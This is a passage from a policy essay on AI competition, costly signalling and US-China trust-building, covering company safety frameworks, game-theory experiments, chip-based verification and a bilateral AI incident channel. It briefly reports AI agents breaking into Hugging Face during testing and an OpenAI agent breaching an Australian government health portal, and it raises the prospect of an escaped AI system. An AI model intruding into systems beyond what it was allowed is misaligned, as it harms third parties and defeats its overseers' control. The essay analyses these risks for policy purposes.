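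Commercial motives also make it hard to tell whether rivalry is the reason a company cuts its tests short. Even a monopoly might do so, because it would lose some income if it spent another month testing a model. Rivalry adds the risk that customers will leave during that month and never come back. The shortened tests of 2025 could reflect either pressure, and OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure probably strengthened both.

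The best evidence that rivalry has made companies less careful is in their written policies. Anthropic said it dropped an unconditional promise because of what competitors might do, and OpenAI named careless competitors as a reason to relax its safeguards. A company that just wanted more freedom could also blame its rivals, but Anthropic had made the promise voluntarily and had to publicly defend dropping it. This evidence only covers promises. Showing that rivalry made the models themselves more dangerous would require finding a precaution that a company skipped because of a competitor.

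### Competing to be safer

Rivals also copy each other's precautions. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. In October 2026 it reorganised its guidelines for model behaviour around five values, including honesty and avoiding harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes their similarity to the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its models.

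Voluntary policies can also become laws. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This may be the strongest argument that one careful company can improve a whole industry. A precaution that puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone is much less of a disadvantage once its competitors have to take it too.

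Precautions that take little effort spread more easily than demanding ones. A company can copy a rival's report format in a few weeks, but it gains no customers by copying a six-month delay. Anthropic's third commitment reflects the same distinction, since it covers only safeguards that would burden Anthropic no more than its competitor and doesn't promise a delay. Written values are also easier to copy than behaviour, and OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully follow its new values.

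Competition for customers does most to improve the kinds of safety that customers can see. A bank that uses an AI model will notice if it makes expensive mistakes, and can switch to another company's model. But the bank can't see whether the developer can contain its next model during training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in the test.

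## What reduces mistrust between rivals without leaving one of them exposed?

A government sees even less of a rival country's AI work than a customer sees of a developer's, and it can't rely on what the rival says. To be believed, a friendly state has to do something a hostile one wouldn't, or let others check what it is doing. Either can be dangerous if its rival turns out to be the aggressor.

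### Small steps, announced in advance

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race that didn't require either side to trust the other at the start. One country announces a small friendly step and invites its rival to respond in kind, but takes the step on schedule whether or not the rival agrees. If the rival responds in kind, the next step is bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the country retaliates just enough to undo the rival's gain and then makes another offer. Throughout, the country keeps its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Osgood called this graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

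President Kennedy came close to following Osgood's plan in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and within ten days the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated this as a successful trial of the plan. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders only eight months earlier, so they might have reached an agreement anyway. Both countries had also just finished long series of atmospheric tests, so neither gave up much by stopping.

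Rivals can easily dismiss a conciliatory step that risks little. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration called this propaganda and went on testing, and Gorbachev ended the halt after 18 months. The failure probably did the Soviet Union little lasting harm, and this low risk is the main reason to start with small steps.

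China's decision in November 2026 to keep its mineral controls suspended, despite the new American chip rule, looks a little like one of Osgood's steps. It was limited and easy to reverse. But Beijing didn't name a response it wanted from Washington, such as licences for particular data centres. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, as saying that Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided, but had "many options" for acting later. An American official could take that as either an offer or a delayed threat.

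### Gestures that an aggressor would avoid

Kydd's theory of reassurance explains how big a first step should be. It should be big enough that an aggressor won't copy it just to win the other side's confidence, but small enough that a friendly state will risk it. Offensive realists think a step of the right size rarely exists, which they call the Goldilocks problem. Kydd argues that one always exists, however little the two sides trust each other.

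Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned his model into a game for money. In each of two rounds, two players chose simultaneously whether to cooperate. In the second round, a friendly player earned the most, $1, if both cooperated. A hostile player earned $1 by defecting while the other cooperated, but only $0.67 if both cooperated. Players of either type earned $0.33 if both defected, and nothing if they cooperated and the other defected. The first-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by a number that the researchers varied. Each player knew their own type but only the odds that the other was friendly.

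Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the other player is friendly. Cooperating first could convince a friendly opponent to cooperate in the second round, which would be worth an extra 67 cents to either type of player. At those odds, that is about 22 cents on average. The price of cooperating first depends on the stakes:

| First-round stakes, compared with the second | Average price for a friendly player | Price for a hostile player | Who should cooperate first? |
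|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 cents | 13 cents | Both types, so the gesture proves little |
| 100% | 11 cents | 33 cents | Only friendly players |
| 300% | 33 cents | $1 | Nobody |

A friendly player gives up less by making the gesture, because it wants to cooperate if the other player is friendly too. A hostile player always gives up a chance to exploit the other player or to protect itself. With these payoffs, the gesture distinguishes friendly players from hostile ones if the first-round stakes are between 67% and 200% of the later ones. If the chance that the other player is friendly drops to 10%, the stakes have to be between 20% and 25%. As Kydd says, a suitable first step still exists, but two very suspicious governments would have to get its size almost exactly right.

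Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. Kydd's mechanism worked, as friendly players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of friendly players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

But they cooperated much less than the model predicted. In 14 of the 18 conditions, it predicted that pairs of friendly players would always end up cooperating. With all levels of trust combined, the best rate for any size of first step was just over 40%. When the other player had a two-in-three chance of being friendly, the rate peaked at 54%. When the chance was only one in three, between 60% and 80% of friendly pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes. So prior trust mattered a lot, although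 Kydd had claimed that states could reassure each other without it.

Many players were too pessimistic. When cooperating first was the better bet for a friendly player, 43.4% defected. In one such situation, they could have expected $0.91 from cooperating and got only $0.65 from defecting. Players who defected also learned less from an opponent's friendly move. They guessed the opponent's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people, not a rational response to the lack of a world government. Officials may be better than students at this kind of reasoning, but a few habitual pessimists in key posts could be enough to keep a good signal from working.

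The best historical case for Kydd's argument is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. The Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons, so it could make the cut without inviting an attack.

An equivalent is harder to find in AI. The 2024 promise to keep AI out of nuclear command required too little sacrifice to prove much, while a government that stopped all advanced training could give up everything it hopes to gain. A suitable first step might be to postpone one large training run, or to let foreign experts watch the safety tests of one important model.

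### Four ways to pay for a signal

Political scientists already knew of two ways a signal can be costly, and Quek's 2021 article *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more. The four differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes it.

| Signal | What the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | A price up front that it can't recover | A developer delays a finished model for six months of tests and loses the sales |
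| Tied hands | A price later, but only if it breaks its word | A president promises the public that AI will never launch nuclear weapons |
| Installment costs | A fixed price later, whatever it does | A government signs a ten-year contract for inspections that it can't cancel |
| Reducible costs | A price up front that it can earn back by acting as promised | A company builds models that outsiders can inspect, and recovers the expense by selling them to cautious customers |

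According to the University of Hong Kong, Quek found in experiments that all four types of cost can make a signal more credible when they are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when low. This makes reducible costs attractive to a state that fears weakening itself, because it gets its money back if its signal was honest.

People who send costly signals tend to overestimate how convincing they are. In Quek's 2016 experiments on threats, players with more resolve were more willing to give up money to prove it, but their opponents backed down less often than those players expected. A government that makes an expensive peaceful gesture could also get a weaker response than it expected, and conclude that its rival is hostile. Quek and Dan Altman also searched the research literature for real examples of sunk-cost signals and found almost no clear ones. Governments prefer to spend money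 on something useful. In AI, useful spending is usually an ambiguous signal, since a data centre built for safety research can also train a more powerful model.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied these four kinds of signal to AI. It compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had published a long account of GPT-4's dangers, but the report argued that the earlier release of ChatGPT had drowned out this message by pushing competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until other companies had released similar products. The report considered this a more credible sign of restraint because Anthropic gave up an early lead.

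The comparison is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A company whose product wasn't ready, or that lacked the computing power to serve many users, would have waited too. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the report led her and Sam Altman, who objected to it, to distrust each other more. The board fired Altman a few weeks later, but he returned within days. According to the University of Hong Kong's page on Quek, the report "triggered the OpenAI implosion". That is probably too strong, because the board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

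A rival can rely on a public promise only to the extent that breaking it would bring a penalty. Anthropic later rewrote its public pledge to pause, apparently without losing much business. Governments can also reinterpret their promises, and a leader who controls the press may never have to explain why.

### Telling people what the other side thinks

Signals are hard to send because each side has to prove something about itself. Correcting a false belief about what the other side thinks is much easier, if someone trustworthy knows the truth. Lees and Cikara's corrections, for example, made Democrats and Republicans less suspicious of each other.

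A 2022 study by Joseph Mernyk and colleagues provides the best evidence on how large and lasting such effects are. Americans overestimated the other party's support for political violence by 245% to 442%. A short correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34% in one experiment, and their willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. The effect was still significant about a month later. A 2024 study by Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 treatments on 32,059 Americans and found that correcting beliefs about the other party was among the best ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices.

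These results are encouraging, but they depend on the truth being better than people feared. Researchers could ask the American and Chinese publics what they want from AI and publish the answers in both countries. This would help if each public imagined the other as more aggressive than it was, but it would do harm if the answers were worse than expected. It also wouldn't reveal what either government intends, and surveying officials wouldn't solve that problem because outsiders wouldn't believe their answers.

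Giving people a different way of thinking about their rivals may help more, though imagining the other side's point of view can backfire, as it did in the experiments with Americans and Chinese. In Voelkel and colleagues' study, stressing a shared identity was one of the strongest ways to reduce dislike between Democrats and Republicans. But Democrats and Republicans already share a country, while Americans and Chinese would have to think of themselves as members of one threatened species.

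At Robbers Cave, a shared problem reduced hostility between the groups only when neither could solve it alone. Some AI risks also require both sides to act, because one country can't stop an escaped AI system running on the other's computers. *China, US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at a conference in Munich, and that the *People's Daily* listed AI safety as a shared challenge before Trump's visit to China. According to the newsletter, the experts it quotes don't speak for the Chinese government.

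### When the rival may be greedy

None of these remedies is enough against a state that would exploit restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a state gets 4 by racing while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If inspectors would catch it cheating with probability *d*, and the rival would then start racing soon enough for both to end up with 2, cheating brings 4 − 2*d* on average. That is less than 3 when *d* is above one half, so even a greedy state would then keep the agreement.

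Verification also helps a state that is merely afraid. In the assurance game, such a state had to be 67% sure that its rival would hold back, because it got nothing if it held back alone. If inspectors give it an 80% chance of catching a cheat in time, its expected payoff from holding back alone rises from 0 to 1.6, and the trust required falls to about 29%. But if a few months of secret work could produce a decisive lead, an accurate report that arrives afterwards is useless.

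Two Cold War treaties show how inspections can make a difference. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so inspections might have eased that fear as well as exposed the Soviet violation. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side station inspectors at the other's sites, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

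Inspectors of AI would have some advantages. Only a few companies make the best chips, and satellites can spot the enormous data centres that use thousands of them. A chip's location is also fairly easy to test by having a computer send it a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away.

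Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. If a secret project used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the project's chips. But the inspectors would need to be confident that the snapshots were genuine, and the developer would need to trust the inspectors not to steal the model.

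In a 2025 review, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six approaches that governments could combine to check on each other's AI development, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They thought that these could eventually work together, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of them. For now, a government can make a fair estimate of how much computing power its rival has in known places, but it can't reliably confirm that the rival isn't using that power to train a forbidden model.

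Hidden chips would be a serious problem for any agreement. The Straits Times cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. The owners of a rented data centre can keep records for an inspector, but smugglers have good reason not to. American export controls may slow China down, but if they push some buyers from renting to smuggling, they may also make a future agreement harder to verify.

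### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described the disappointing Geneva talks as "candid and constructive". The first real agreement came six months later in Peru. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reports that, according to the White House, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement included no way to verify compliance. Verification would be hard to design, since an inspector who could examine the software that controls a country's missiles might learn how to disable them. The agreement is best understood as a low-risk first step of the kind Osgood wanted, useful mainly if a bigger one follows.

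In early September 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official US-China talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. The talks had taken place by 24 September, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the Washington summit that week, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Its fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for all AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

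According to bdnews24 (2026), Bessent said in his speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This could make both countries safer even if they distrust each other, because Americans also benefit when a Chinese company finds a dangerous flaw in its own model.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The first phrase covers every military decision and the second only major actions, so it isn't clear whether the understanding would apply to a drone that picks its own targets. According to China's state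 news agency, Xi said more broadly that AI should remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions.

VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. A president who broke a written promise might face embarrassing questions, but it is much easier to deny breaking an oral promise that a third person described on television.

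During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The day after the meeting, he announced at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump and reports that he gave no details. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders.

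Trump also still thought of AI as a contest. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that at the same press conference he repeated his line that whoever wins in AI wins. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it kept its technological lead. That could suit China too, but only if Beijing thinks a shared accident is a bigger danger than staying in second place permanently. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

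### What the incident channel still lacks

The two governments have agreed that there should be a channel for AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in September that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a call, or what each side would tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an obvious trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. This is now a realistic case, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. But a government can only warn others about incidents it knows of. Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to handle the notifications.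 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel would be most valuable if it helped officials tell them apart, but an attacker might also claim to have had an accident. Suppose American officials think an AI attack on a hospital is equally likely to have been accidental or deliberate, and Beijing calls to say it was an accident. If Beijing would make that call 90% of the time after a real accident and 70% of the time after a deliberate attack, the call should raise the officials' estimate of an accident only to about 56%. If Beijing also hands over detailed logs, which it could supply 80% of the time after an accident but fake only 10% of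 the time after an attack, the estimate should rise to about 91%.

So the channel needs rules about evidence as well as a phone line. Those rules will be hard to write, because logs that prove an incident was an accident could also reveal how a company's best model works. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular conversations about minor incidents might make officials more willing to answer during a major one, and would show whether the channel works before anyone depends on it.

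### The case against talking

Sceptics have two main worries about such talks. The first is that China will exploit them to learn how American companies test their models, to win looser chip controls or to gain time. The second is that the talks may achieve little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe that it can catch up, so it has reason to resist anything that would keep it in second place. Even so, he thought that talking could help both governments understand the risks.

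How exposed the United States would be depends on what it shares. A method for testing whether a model tries to deceive its users is fairly safe to share, but a list of the questions that best reveal whether a model can design a biological weapon would also guide anyone who wanted to build one. The two governments could compare results on deception tests while keeping their weapons tests secret.

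Analysts disagree about whether chip export controls should be part of safety talks. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. Triolo criticizes an Anthropic policy memo for not explaining how safety talks could survive "sharper competitive denial", but he doesn't propose trading the controls for a pact in the article. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping export controls out of the safety dialogue, so that neither side has to make concessions to share information.

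If Mallaby's trade happened all at once, it would leave the United States more exposed than China, which could quit the pact after a year and keep the chips. Washington could reduce this risk by releasing chips in small batches, each after inspectors had confirmed that China was complying. China would have a similar objection to inspections, because it couldn't take back what Americans had learned from them.

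The other worry is that talks will replace limits. Leaders can point to a dialogue when voters ask what they are doing about AI, even if it never restricts anyone. KJZZ reported that Trump's trip produced mostly agreements to continue discussions. But Trump opposed new limits before the dialogue began, so the talks have not obviously replaced any he would otherwise have accepted.

The Brookings proposal carries some of this risk. It would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until gradual confidence-building had restored "a minimum level of trust". That is sensible if both countries are mainly afraid. But if one of them is greedy, trust may never develop, or may be misplaced, and only verified limits would be worth having. The two governments could work on trust and verification at the same time, by exchanging safety information now and having their engineers jointly test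 ways to inspect chips. A joint test would commit neither country to a limit, and if one refused even to begin, the other would learn more from that than from another friendly summit.
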